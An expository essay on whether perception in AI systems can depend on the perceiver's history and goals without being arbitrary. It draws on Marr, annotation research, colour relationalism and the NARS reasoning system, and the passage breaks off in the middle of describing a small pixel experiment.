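# Whether perception in AI systems can be subjective without being arbitrary

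## The claim that machine perception should be subjective

Perception is the process by which an animal or a machine organises and interprets what its senses deliver, and two perceivers can do this differently with the same scene. Suppose that a housefly and a person both face an elephant a hundred yards away. The person sees a large animal at a safe distance. The fly registers a small patch moving at some angle in its field of view, and it may set off in pursuit, because from there the elephant looks about as wide as another fly does from a few inches away. (An elephant 6 metres long at 91 metres and a fly 7 millimetres long at 10 centimetres both span roughly 4 degrees.)

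A percept is what a system takes its input to show, such as a large, distant animal for the person or a small thing worth chasing for the fly. It differs from the raw signal, which is a pattern of light on the eye or a grid of brightness values from a camera. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides what the system does. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current computer vision, a representation is usually a vector (a list of numbers).

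Computer vision has mostly aimed at the kind of percept a person has, one that describes the scene as it is. Some AI researchers think this is the wrong aim for a general-purpose machine. Pei Wang and Patrick Hammer made the case most directly in 2018, arguing that what a machine perceives should depend on its experience and its current needs. They called such perception subjective but denied that this makes it arbitrary.

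### Vision as recovering what is there

The best-known version of the opposing view comes from David Marr, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s. In *Vision* (1982), he defined seeing as working out from images what things are in the world and where they are. He treated this as a computation, and his first question about any computation was what it computes and why.

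Marr's example is a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier or on whether the shopper pays for them in two piles. Buying an item and then returning it should leave the total unchanged. These conditions define addition, so there is one right total, regardless of who operates the register or which numerals it prints. Marr wanted to define vision in the same way, so he looked for constraints in general facts about the physical world, for instance that matter forms smooth surfaces and that the edges of objects are mostly continuous.

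The computation is hard because every brightness value in an image depends jointly on the shape of the surfaces, how much light they reflect, the lighting, and the position of the viewer. Marr proposed to separate these factors in stages, with each description depending less on the viewer than the one before. The first, the primal sketch, marks the edges, blobs and groupings in the flat image. The second, the 2½-D sketch, gives the slant and rough depth of each visible surface as seen from the viewer's position. The last gives the three-dimensional shape of an object in coordinates fixed to the object, so that the description stays the same when the viewer walks around it.

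Marr himself used the word "subjective" for what a fly gets from its eyes. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio had worked out the fly's steering in detail, and the visual input to its horizontal control comes down to

R = D(ψ) − r(ψ)ψ̇

where ψ is the direction of the target in the fly's visual field and ψ̇ is the rate at which that direction changes. The term D keeps the target centred, and r is roughly constant. Nothing in the formula stands for the target's true size, distance or speed. With another fly a few inches off, the rule leads to an interception; with an elephant it fails, because the built-in constants suit only the nearby fly. Marr thought that the fly could afford the wasted trips, and that turning its measurements into more objective ones would take much more computation.

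Marr drew on clinical evidence for his belief that human vision does go further. In a 1973 lecture, the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described patients with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many had lost language and could neither name an object nor state its use, but they could still convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. At the time, many programmers assumed that a machine would need every kind of knowledge to recognise anything; one program identified a telephone partly by using the information that telephones are black and stand on desks. Marr concluded from Warrington's patients that vision can determine an object's shape without knowledge of its use. If he was right, at least one part of a percept does not depend on that knowledge. This is limited evidence for a general theory, though, and Marr granted that vision sometimes needs help from knowledge.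 He once identified a brown blob among his lettuces as a rabbit when the visual information alone was not enough.

Marr was less of an objectivist than his critics tend to suggest. His definition of vision calls for a description "useful to the viewer", and he found it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations. In one jumping spider, the retina consists of two strips that form a V, and it serves to pick out a red mark of the same shape. Anything ahead that carries this mark on its back is a mate, and anything else may be food. Marr pointed out that every representation makes some information easy to get at and the rest hard to recover. For example, it is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten, but much harder when the same number is written in binary as 1111101000. What a description leaves out may therefore depend on its purpose, but Marr still expected human vision,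 when it runs correctly, to yield a true description of what is there.

It is also disputed whether "what is there" has a definite answer. The philosopher J. L. Austin asked which posture shows a cat's real shape, and thought the question had no answer. Marr replied that there are procedures for describing a cat's shape to any precision one likes. Shimon Edelman later objected to Marr that the division of natural scenes into nameable objects, including their boundaries, is a matter of interpretation and relative to the observer. Marr and Edelman can both be right, because a thing's shape is a matter of fact once someone has settled what counts as the thing and how finely to describe it, and Edelman's point is about how that gets settled. One of Marr's own examples supports Edelman. Up close, the surfaces in a wheat field are the separate stems, but from far away the surface is the whole field.

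### One right label per picture

Later computer vision largely replaced hand-designed stages with learning from examples, but it still assumed that each input has one right answer. In supervised learning, people label a large set of inputs, and a program adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. The assumption of a single true label has long dominated the field, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), which finds it in the standard textbooks.

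Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the assumption out as an equation:

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>

Here Y is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, μ is the true label, and ε is error. The subscript on μ matters because it shows what the true value belongs to. The equation comes from survey research, where the true value belongs to the person who answers. If a survey asks how much television people watch, one respondent's true answer may be three hours and another's none. In supervised learning, the true value belongs to the item, so when two annotators disagree, at least one of them has made an error. Chew and others who study annotators then have to find its source in the difficulty of the item, the annotator's habits, or a temporary cause such as fatigue.

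The same framework has a second version, in which the true label may differ between annotators. Chew and colleagues intend this version for value-laden tasks such as spotting hate speech, and they offer a statistical check of which version better fits a given set of labels.

Recognising objects in photographs is a less safe case for the first version than the field's habits suggest, because many photographs show several things. ImageNet-1k sorts photographs into a thousand classes and gives each image one official label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes top-1 accuracy on it, the share of images for which a program's first choice matches the official label, as still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators relabelled 625 of the classes and found more than one valid label for roughly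 40% of the images, and no valid label for about 5%. Estimates of the multi-label share vary with who counts and how. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts it at around 16% for the original ImageNet test images and 48% for a newer set, ImageNetV2.

These figures are evidence against giving each image a single label, but not yet against there being a right answer, since a photograph of a lamp on a desk has the same two correct labels for everybody. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* raises a problem for the idea of a right answer too. Its annotators were first told to label every object they could find. Some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and using the context, so the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The organisers then asked only for the objects that stand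 out on first viewing. That brought the answers closer to a common standard, but by fixing in advance what the perceiver was trying to do and how hard to look.

None of this matters much where the task itself fixes what counts as correct. The amount written on a cheque does not vary with the reader's history, and a bank wants every machine to read it alike. Having one right answer also lets engineers count errors and compare systems fairly. In *A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* (2022), a longer restatement of their proposal written with a colleague, Wang and Hammer grant that the objective view is proper for the many applications with well-defined criteria of correctness. They object to extending it to a machine that must cope with situations nobody specified beforehand.

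### The claim of 2018 and its forerunner

Wang designed NARS, a reasoning system that bases all its beliefs on its own experience, and the 2018 proposal would add perception to it. The system would build a percept from the patterns and concepts it already has, according to its current needs. Two systems may therefore perceive the same situation differently, and so may one system at different times, though Wang and Hammer expect some similarity. They reject the idea that perception should map every input to a unique correct representation. They use "subjective" to mean "depending on the system's past experience and current status", as opposed to arbitrary or random.

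According to the 2022 article, a system perceives correctly if it forms stable and coherent models of its environment and can use them to reach its goals. Objectivity then means agreement between perceivers. The article acknowledges that progress in machine perception becomes hard to measure when nobody can define the correct way to perceive every stimulus.

A more serious difficulty is that agreement on how things look is too weak a standard of objectivity. A straight stick half under water looks bent to every human observer, but it is still straight. Wang and his colleagues have a partial answer, because the scientific consensus they have in mind pools many bodies of knowledge, and people who pull the stick out or run a hand along it soon stop agreeing that it is bent. But then people correct their error because of the further evidence, and their agreement follows from that evidence.

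The denial of arbitrariness already appears in Wang's two-page note of 1998, *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, twenty years before the 2018 paper. The note contrasts his design, NARS, with the standard logical treatment of meaning, in which an interpretation ties each term of a language to something in an outside domain, regardless of the experience of the system using the language. In NARS, a term's meaning consists of the relations to other terms that the system has experienced or derived. This makes meaning and truth "subjective and dynamic", in Wang's words, but he denied that it makes them arbitrary, for two reasons. Systems that share an environment and communicate will have overlapping experience, so they will hold common, though not identical, opinions. Within one system, certain relations will become stable even as new experience keeps arriving.

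The two denials rest on different grounds. In 1998 Wang appealed to overlap and stability. The 2018 gloss relies on dependence, meaning that a percept is not arbitrary if it follows from the system's history and state. Dependence is much easier to satisfy. A broken thermometer's reading follows entirely from its history and state, but may have nothing to do with the temperature. Overlap is a stricter requirement, but it holds only if the systems share a world and talk to each other, and Wang argued for it in a system whose only input was sentences. He expected the theory to extend to machines with sensors but did not show in the note that it does.

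### Three senses of "subjective"

Part of the resistance to the claim comes from the word "subjective", which has several meanings. People call a state subjective when there is something it is like to be in it. They call a description subjective when it depends on the perceiver's sensors, history or goals as well as on the thing perceived; "perceiver-dependent" is a clearer name for this. They also call a judgement subjective when it is a mere opinion that no fact can settle.

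The philosopher John Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, distinguished an ontological sense of "subjective" from an epistemic one. Pains, tickles and itches are ontologically subjective because they exist only when a conscious subject has them, whereas mountains and molecules exist whether or not anyone is conscious. The epistemic sense concerns claims and how people can settle them. "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds" is epistemically objective because its truth does not depend on the investigator's feelings or attitudes, while "Bill Clinton is a good president" is epistemically subjective. Searle drew the distinction to defend a science of consciousness. Some had argued that no such science is possible because science is objective and consciousness is subjective, and he replied that this argument confuses the two senses. Doctors routinely establish facts about pain, although a pain exists only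 for the person who has it.

Searle did not discuss perceiver-dependence in these terms, but his distinction also applies to it. The elephant spans about four degrees of the fly's visual field, an angle that depends on the fly's position as well as on the elephant, but anyone with a measuring tape can check it. A percept that depends on the perceiver's history can be checked too. An investigator can find out what two annotators with different training each take a picture to show, and why, without sharing either one's outlook. So being felt or perceiver-dependent does not make a state a matter of opinion.

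The distinction does not show that every perceiver-dependent percept is non-arbitrary. Judgements about who is a good president also vary with the judge's history and goals, and dependence on the perceiver does not settle whether there is anything to be right or wrong about.

Wang and Hammer claim that machine perception should depend on the perceiver. Their 2022 article uses the phrase "subjective experience", which could suggest feelings, but in the 1998 note Wang defined a system's experience as the stream of sentences it receives as input. A machine can have experience in that sense whether or not there is anything it is like to be the machine.

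Wang and Hammer's claim still lacks a standard for distinguishing a percept that depends on both its perceiver and the world from one that depends only on its perceiver, like the broken thermometer's reading. We need such a standard to ask whether the two influences they want to allow, past experience and present goals, make a percept arbitrary or help make it a good one. The 1998 argument also includes the prediction that learners who share a world will come to perceive much of it alike, and experiments can partly determine how far they do.

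## What would make a percept arbitrary

People call things arbitrary for at least four reasons. The rule that traffic keeps to the left is arbitrary because keeping to the right would work equally well. A wild guess is arbitrary because it isn't based on the facts. The winner of a raffle is arbitrary because chance decided the draw. A ranking of ice-cream flavours is arbitrary if nothing could show it to be wrong. A percept could be arbitrary in any of these ways, but being arbitrary in the way the traffic rule is would not be a flaw.

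### Why a free choice of code is harmless

A neural network that sorts fruit has to represent lemons and limes by some vectors or other, and nothing about the fruit dictates which. Suppose that the vectors have only two entries, and that a typical lemon comes out as (3, 0) and a typical lime as (0, 4). The two points are 5 units apart. If an engineer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the lemon moves to (0, 3) and the lime to (−4, 0), and they are still 5 units apart. The same holds for vectors with any number of entries. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so for any two vectors x and y

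(Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y

Rotating the vectors by Q preserves their dot products, and therefore the distances and angles between them. It also preserves the network's answers, provided the engineer adjusts the next stage to match. If that stage multiplied x by the weights w, it now needs the weights Qw.

For each picture, both networks identify the same fruit. They have the same percepts despite their different representations, much as an English speaker and a French speaker can agree about a lemon while using different words for it, so no test needs to rule this case out.

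### Four tests

A percept that the world did not constrain would be the same whatever was in front of the perceiver. We can test for this by changing the world and seeing whether the percept changes too. The percept does not have to register everything. Someone may see that a lamp is on without noticing the colour of its shade, but switching the lamp off should change what they see. A broken thermometer fails the test because its reading stays the same when the room warms up.

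Accidental differences between perceivers need a different check. Two machines may have the same camera, past experience and task and still disagree about a photograph because their training began from different random numbers. Such a disagreement would carry no information about the photograph or about what either machine had learned. The explanation test therefore requires that differences between perceivers come from their sensors, past experience or goals. Wang and Hammer (2018) set roughly the same requirement. Passing the test is not enough to show that a percept isn't arbitrary, since the broken thermometer passes, and so does wishful seeing, which a person's hopes explain.

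That leaves the complaint about the ice-cream ranking. Calling a percept correct would mean nothing if nothing could show it to be mistaken. The error test requires that the percept can be wrong, so something other than the perceiver's present response must determine whether it is right. The correction test requires that further evidence can put it right. A percept that was wrong in a way nobody could ever discover might pass the error test but fail the correction test, and the perceiver would then get no benefit from there being a standard.

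| Sense of "arbitrary" | Test that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Free choice of code | None needed |
| No constraint by the world | Change test: the percept changes when the world changes |
| Accident | Explanation test: sensors, histories or goals explain differences between perceivers |
| No standard of error | Error test: the percept can turn out wrong. Correction test: further evidence can correct it |

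A percept can be corrected without changing how the thing looks. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out of them make people see the sides of a white triangle that nobody has drawn. The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen points out in *Perception as construction of the world* that covering the discs reveals blank paper between them, and that people who know this still see the triangle. But they no longer believe the sides are drawn, and that correction is enough to keep the percept from being arbitrary.

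A percept can also pass all four tests and still be false. The stick that looks bent in water is an example, because it looks different when someone moves it, people with ordinary eyesight see it the same way from the same position, and touching it reveals the mistake.

### Four hard cases

A round coin seen at a slant projects an ellipse to the eye. The ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long one is roughly the cosine of the tilt, so at 60 degrees it is about half as wide as it is long. The coin may project quite different ellipses to two people on opposite sides of a table, but their positions explain the difference, and either of them can get up and look from the other side. A camera placed on one of their chairs would record the same ellipse as the person sitting there. Either person can also be wrong, by taking the coin itself to be oval or by misjudging how narrow it looks from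 the chair. In *Colour Relationalism, Contextualism, and Self-Locating Contents*, Keith Allen (2011) considers the idea that experience presents properties such as being elliptical from this angle, and adds that such a property may not depend on any mind.

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube. The drawing stays the same, but the viewer sees sometimes one face in front and sometimes the opposite one. Any flat picture leaves depth undetermined. Hyvärinen compares the problem to recovering two numbers from their sum: if x + y = 10, the numbers might be 5 and 5, 7 and 3, or any of infinitely many other pairs. A further assumption, such as that the numbers differ by 4, narrows the choice to 7 and 3 but doesn't determine which is x. Similarly, the lines of the Necker cube rule out most solid shapes, and an expectation of right angles and equal edges rules out most of the rest,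 but two cubes remain and nothing in the drawing favours either.

So the percept is arbitrary in only one respect. It passes the change test, since a drawing of a pyramid would look different. But if two viewers see different faces in front at a given moment, the reason may be where each happened to look first, which is an accident under the explanation test. The results of the other two tests depend on what the lines are for. If they record a real wire cube, one reading is wrong, and a viewer can find out which by walking around the cube. If they are just lines on paper, neither reading is wrong, because the drawing has no front face.

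A hallucination fails the change test, because someone who hallucinates an elephant would see it whether or not an elephant was there. If an elephant happened to be standing in that spot, the percept would be true but still arbitrary. A typical hallucination passes the error test, however, because it is wrong, and touch or a second witness may correct it. It may also be informative in another way. Mohan Matthen argues in *Color Experience* that a person who hallucinates an orange fruit can still learn from the experience that orange is a yellowish colour. The person learns how colours resemble each other, but not whether there is any fruit.

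Suppose a thermometer marks freezing water as 100 and boiling water as 0. Its reading is always 100 minus the Celsius temperature, so anyone who knows the scale can use it. It passes every test, and its scale is a freely chosen code. But a thermometer with an ordinary scale that reads 71 in a room at 70 degrees is wrong. To tell an unusual scale from a faulty instrument, we have to know what the readings stand for. Philosophers of colour disagree about what the percepts in human colour vision stand for.

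### The argument that colours are relations

Unique green is the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. People with normal colour vision differ over where in the spectrum it lies. In a study by Schefrin and Werner, cited in *Locating the Unique Hues*, the wavelengths that people saw as unique green ranged from 21 nanometres below the average to 27 above it, a spread of 48 nanometres in a visible spectrum of about 300. This range overlapped with the range for unique blue, so a light that looks pure green to some normal observers looks pure blue to others.

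In *Color Relationalism*, Jonathan Cohen uses such differences to argue, in five steps, that colours are relations between things, perceivers and viewing conditions.

1. A chip looks unique green to one person and slightly yellowish to another, though both have normal vision and the viewing conditions are the same.
2. Each percept represents the chip as having a certain colour. So either neither percept is right, or exactly one is, or both are.
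3. It would be too sceptical to say that neither is right. Better light does not remove such differences, so hardly anyone would ever see a colour correctly.
4. Nothing non-arbitrary could make one of them right and the other wrong.
5. So both are right, and the best explanation is that the chip is unique green for one perceiver and yellowish green for the other.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Cohen defends this step by arguing that the two percepts are symmetrical, so any physical or psychological fact that someone might cite in favour of one has a counterpart for the other. He is asking what could make one percept right, not how anyone would find out. Appealing to the normal perceiver does not help, because both people are normal. Siding with the majority would not help either, since the majority can change while the chip stays the same.

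The last step removes the apparent contradiction. Aristotle was Alexander's teacher, which leaves open whether he also taught Cleopatra. Similarly, if a chip is green for perceiver S in circumstances C, nothing follows about its colour for anyone else. Cohen offers this as an inference to the best explanation.

The reasoning also applies beyond disagreements between people. The same strip of paper looks lighter and greener against a yellowish background, and darker and yellower against a greenish one. In *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, Cohen adds the case of pigeons, whose colour vision has four dimensions where ours has three. Some pairs of surfaces match for people but not for pigeons. Treating one percept as the correct one might be tolerable in a single case, but Cohen thinks such choices look worse as their number grows.

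### Could one perceiver simply be right?

Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, reject step 4. They imagine two normal perceivers, Brit and Mitt, looking at a chip that is in fact unique green. Brit sees it as unique green and Mitt as slightly yellowish. The chip is the way it looks to Brit, so she is right and Mitt is wrong. Nobody may ever know which of them is right, but this ignorance is confined to fine shades. Everyone can know that lemons are yellow and that red cabbages are purple. Slight variation in how people see fine shades is also unsurprising from an evolutionary point of view.

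A reviewer of Cohen's book *The Red and the Real* gives a short argument for the same conclusion. At least one of the two percepts is right, and they conflict, so exactly one is right, even if we cannot identify it.

This reply shows that the demand for a non-arbitrary winner is ambiguous. In *Unknowable Color Facts*, Brian Cutter agrees that it would be arbitrary to declare one perceiver right rather than the other. But someone who says only that exactly one of them is right has not declared which one. The philosopher's verdict would be arbitrary, but it does not follow that either percept is.

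Cohen replies that Byrne and Hilbert define a correct percept without explaining why one person's percept meets the definition and the other's does not. He does not think more science would help. Even if researchers traced every step from the chip to each person's brain, they would have two causal histories and still need a reason to prefer one. Evolution does not provide that reason, because human eyes evolved under many kinds of light and against many backgrounds. People have searched for such a reason for several centuries without finding one, which Cohen takes as evidence, though not conclusive, that none exists.

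Byrne and Hilbert argued by comparison, imagining a group of intelligent but imperfectly calibrated thermometers. Some think that it is 69°F, some 70 and some 71. None of them can check, yet some are right. Cohen (2007) replies in *Color, Variation, and the Appeal to Essences* with a group of people who disagree about whether a joke is funny. It would be a mistake to insist that some of these people are right and the rest wrong. On his account, this is because being funny has no underlying nature that settles the matter whatever anyone thinks, whereas temperature does, namely the average energy of moving molecules.

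To decide whether colour is more like temperature or humour, Cohen looks at how people reason. Before anyone knew what temperature was, people expected things at the same temperature to behave alike, for instance in melting ice. They don't expect this of all funny things, and Cohen thinks they don't expect it of all red things either. He tentatively concludes that colour is more like humour.

The conclusion should be tentative, because how people reason about colour is indirect evidence of what colour is, and Cohen accepts that later discoveries could overturn their habits of reasoning. Byrne and Hilbert also propose a candidate for the underlying nature of colour, the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Instruments can measure this, and nobody disputes the result. But the measurements alone do not determine which surfaces count as unique green, and the people who might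 determine it disagree. Cutter grants that a complete theory of how brain states represent the world could settle the question, but it might take a breakthrough that is hard to imagine now.

The outcome of this dispute matters less to the four tests than one might expect. Differences in lens pigment and in the eye's light-sensitive cells largely explain why Brit and Mitt disagree, and both would see a change if someone repainted the chip. So neither percept is an accident or a free invention. If Byrne and Hilbert are right, Mitt's percept passes the error test but fails the correction test, because he could not discover his mistake however long he looked. Ordinary colour judgements pass both tests. In Matthen's example, a woman who doubts that a fruit is orange can check by putting on her glasses, taking the fruit to the window and turning it over in her hands.

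### Whether relationalism leaves room for error

If a chip is green for Mitt whenever it looks green to Mitt, he seems unable to get its colour wrong. Relationalism would then clear him of error by giving up the error test. Cohen denies this and describes three kinds of colour error that a relationalist can accept.

Cohen's relationalism, which holds that a thing's colour is relative to a perceiver and viewing conditions, allows for three kinds of colour error. One is hallucination, where a person sees a pink elephant and there is no elephant. Another has a freakish cause. If a tomato with telekinetic powers stimulated someone's brain directly, without affecting the eye, the relationalist could refuse to count the resulting appearance as the tomato's colour. The third kind is much more common. Low-pressure sodium lamps, which light some car parks, can make a coloured thing look grey. Cohen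 accepts that it really is grey for this perceiver in this light. But a person who does not know about the lamp will wrongly conclude that the thing is grey in the everyday sense, which Cohen spells out as grey for the relevant kind of perceiver in the relevant kind of conditions.

Cohen therefore needs two sorts of colour. Vision represents fine-grained colours, which are relative to a detailed specification of the perceiver's visual system and the circumstances. Thought and talk are about coarse-grained colours, which are relative to broad types of perceiver and circumstance supplied by context.

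Allen objects that this moves nearly all error out of perception and into belief. His example is a form of synaesthesia in which a person who looks at a printed black 6 sees that it is black and also experiences green. We would naturally say that the 6 is black and merely appears green, but the relationalist seems forced to say that it is both black and green for that person. Cohen could call the cause deviant, as with the tomato, but Allen doubts that synaesthesia is abnormal in the required way. He also thinks dismissing an unusual perceiver's causes as deviant sounds like the favouritism that relationalism was meant to avoid.

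Byrne and Hilbert argue that fine-grained colours make perceptual error possible again. If Brit's visual system misjudges the brightness of the light, it will represent the chip as unique green for her in a light other than the actual one, and the chip may not have that property. So relationalism does not guarantee that both perceivers are right.

They also think that fine-grained colours are too fine to be useful. Replacing a banana with an orange changes the fine-grained colour of every other fruit in the bowl, because the surroundings have changed, even if those fruits look the same. A shopper who has learned that slightly yellowish-green tomatoes taste best relies on a colour that recurs from one day to the next. Cohen agrees that coarse-grained colours serve this purpose. But then unique green, in the everyday sense, is unique green for normal perceivers in normal conditions. Since normal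 perceivers disagree, nothing has that colour. Brit is therefore wrong when she calls the chip unique green, and what Mitt says about it is wrong too, even though the theory was designed to make both perceivers right.

The objection is strong against Cohen's treatment of pure shades, but weaker against the general idea that a percept can be relative to a kind of perceiver and still be open to error. "Poisonous to humans" is relative to a species, yet people have made fatal mistakes about what is poisonous to them. The error test requires a description of the perceiver and the conditions that does not simply repeat the perceiver's present response. "Green for people with ordinary eyes in daylight" meets this requirement, but "whatever colour it seems to me now" does not.

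### Are the computations of perception arbitrary?

Hyvärinen appears to contradict the claim that subjective perception need not be arbitrary. He calls perception "a result of unreliable and somewhat arbitrary computations" and denies that it recovers an underlying truth perfectly and objectively. He reasons that the senses deliver too little information, so the brain or the machine fills the gaps with prior assumptions about what the world is usually like. For example, a green car and a green Martian would produce the same flash as they passed the window, and people conclude that it was a car because cars are much more common.

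On his account, part of a perceiver's prior is common to all humans, such as the expectation that contours are continuous. Part comes from the individual's own experience, and part depends on where the perceiver is at the moment. Two people may therefore fill the same gap differently, each using what they have learned.

Hyvärinen needs only one of the four senses of "arbitrary", accident, and only a mild form of it. Where a person grew up is an accident relative to the object now in front of them, but not relative to the person, whose history explains the percept. The percept therefore passes the explanation test. A stronger form of accident would apply where the input and the prior together leave a tie, as they do with the Necker cube. His argument does not support the claim that perception is unconstrained by the world, since the flash at the window constrains it. Nor does it show that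 percepts have no standard, since he describes illusions as inferences that go wrong, which requires a standard for them to fail.

Hyvärinen goes further and suggests that two people can see the same thing differently and that both can be equally valid. That may be true in some cases, but it does not follow from the uncertainty of perception. He quotes a Japanese poem in which someone claps by a pond. The carp come to be fed, the birds are frightened, and a maid from a nearby inn brings tea because she thinks a customer is calling. Each response makes sense given the creature's past and needs. But if the person was clapping for the carp, the maid is mistaken, and she will find out when she arrives.

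## A reasoning system built to perceive from its own experience

NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) can correct its beliefs, much as the maid at the pond corrects her sensible first guess when she sees who was clapping. Wang designed it to hold no belief about the world as an axiom, so later evidence can change any of them. The system stores two numbers with each belief, one for the direction in which the evidence points and one for how much evidence there is. One can use these numbers to calculate how far two machines with different experiences will disagree and whether the disagreement will last.

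Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time. Its memory and processing power are limited, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and new information may contradict the old. The system cannot wait for a complete description of its surroundings, so it has to act on its experience so far.

### What a term means to the system

Each concept in NARS has a name, which Wang calls a term. The simplest kind of statement links two terms by a relation called inheritance, written as an arrow:

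raven → bird

This means roughly that ravens are a kind of bird. The relation can be chained, so the system can derive "raven → animal" from "raven → bird" and "bird → animal". The system also uses compound terms, which combine simpler ones, and statements about events and its own actions.

In 1998, Wang contrasted NARS with model-theoretic semantics, the standard logical treatment of meaning, which goes back to Alfred Tarski. This semantics ties the word "raven" to the ravens in an outside domain, called a model, and "raven → bird" is true if every raven in the model is a bird.

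In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) accepted this approach for mathematics but not for NARS. A designer can use a model to interpret the words, but the model gives the machine no reason to treat one word differently from another. Also, if a true statement is one that no new information could overturn, a machine that may always receive new information can never count anything as true.

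His alternative, experience-grounded semantics, defines both meaning and truth by what the system has experienced. As in the 1998 note, a term's meaning lies in its relations with other terms, in this case the subtypes and broader types that the system knows it has. If "bird" has never occurred in the input, it means nothing to the system, even if the programmer knows the word well. Once the system receives "bird → animal", the term has a little meaning, and every further statement about birds adds some. It may never mean quite what it means to a person, who has also seen and heard birds.

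Ordinary logic starts from a world already divided into objects with properties. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online introduction to these ideas, describes NARS as starting instead with elementary percepts and actions and building larger patterns out of those that recur. Some of these patterns correspond to what people call objects, though their boundaries are fuzzy and depend on context. Edelman similarly argues against Marr that dividing a scene into things is a matter of interpretation.

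Wang again denied that this makes meaning arbitrary. A programmer could replace the term "bird" with "x17" throughout without changing anything, but the relations between terms are not arbitrary, because they record the system's input. Stevan Harnad had complained that symbols explained only by other symbols are circular, like the entries in a dictionary. Wang replied that the relations between terms arise from the system's interactions with its environment, and that the inheritance relation has a fixed, built-in meaning.

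The strength of the reply depends on the quality of the input. In 2004, NARS still received only sentences, so its only contact with the world was through the people who typed them. Wang noted that a person who controls the input can make the system firmly believe a falsehood. Sensors would help because they supply evidence that nobody has first put into words.

### How the system weighs evidence

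For any statement, let w be the amount of evidence the system has and w⁺ the part of it that is positive. The truth-value of the statement consists of a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is a positive number, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence that favours the statement. Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by what the total would be after k more pieces, so it shows how far new evidence could still move the frequency. In Wang's example, the system believes that ravens are black with a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11. This belief is as strong as if the system had checked ten ravens and found nine black. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, since that would take infinite evidence.

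Evidence for an inheritance statement such as "bird → animal" comes from both more specific and more general terms. A robin supports this statement because it is recorded in the system as both a bird and an animal. The term "living thing" supports it because both birds and animals are recorded as living things. A kind of bird that turned out not to be an animal would count against it.

Frequency alone does not show how much evidence it is based on, which affects how much a new case will change it. One positive case out of two and 500 out of 1,000 both give a frequency of 0.50, but with k = 1 the confidences are 0.67 and 0.999. One more positive case raises the first frequency to 0.67 and leaves the second at about 0.50.

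When the system has two beliefs about the same statement that rest on separate evidence, it merges them by the revision rule. The rule turns each confidence back into an amount of evidence, w = kc / (1 − c), and adds the amounts:

f = (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k)

The evidence has to be separate, or the system would count some of it twice.

A failed prediction also counts as evidence. Suppose the system has seen nine black ravens out of ten, predicts that the next will be black, and sees a white one. The frequency falls from 0.90 to 0.82, while the confidence rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92. The system now expects a smaller share of ravens to be black and is more confident in that estimate. A percept built from such beliefs can pass the correction test if the relevant evidence arrives.

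### Two systems with different pasts

Imagine two robots, A and B, that run the same program with k = 1. Each has to learn whether a dark strip on the floor marks a step. In A's experience, 8 out of 10 dark strips marked a step, while in B's only 1 out of 5 did. Because of these different histories, when they meet the same strip, A perceives a step and B perceives a mark on a flat floor.

| | A: cases | A: f | A: c | B: cases | B: f | B: c |
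|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| After the same 100 new cases, 60 positive | 68 of 110 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 61 of 105 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| After different new cases, 80 of 100 positive for A and 20 of 100 for B | 88 of 110 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 21 of 105 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

If both robots then see the same hundred strips, sixty of them at steps, the gap between their frequencies shrinks from 0.60 to about 0.04. After a thousand shared cases at the same rate, it would be 0.004. Neither robot has to persuade the other, because the shared cases outweigh the early ones, though the early ones still count. The same thing happens under certain conditions in Bayesian theorems on agreement.

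In the last row, the robots work in different buildings. Most dark strips in A's building are the edges of steps, while most in B's are paint. After each robot sees a hundred more cases, both are more confident, but the gap between them is still 0.60 because they have seen different things. This lasting difference is not arbitrary, since neither robot is mistaken about its own building.

Either robot could go wrong if it changed buildings. If B moved to A's building after its hundred cases, it would need more than 105 further strips, at the local rate of 80%, before its overall frequency rose above one half. With only its original five cases, it would have needed more than five. Confidence built on many cases protects a belief from a run of bad luck, but it also slows correction when circumstances change. A robot would do better with a finer concept that distinguishes the buildings. "Dark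 strips in the old building mark steps" and "dark strips in the new building are paint" can both be true, so the robot could learn one without unlearning the other.

### A first trial on 25 pixels

To apply this logic to images, Wang and his colleagues treat each pixel as a small statement. The statement says that a sensor at a certain position detects brightness, with the strength of the signal as its frequency and the reliability of the signal as its confidence. Wang and Hammer (2018), in *Perception from an AGI Perspective*, tried this out on images five pixels wide and five high. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can take on problems of many kinds.)

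They gave the system a diamond of eight bright pixels and a cross of nine, each with its name. Then they entered a noisy figure and asked what it was. Four of the diamond's eight pixels were fully bright in the new figure, three were half bright and one was dark. Two pixels outside the diamond were also half bright.

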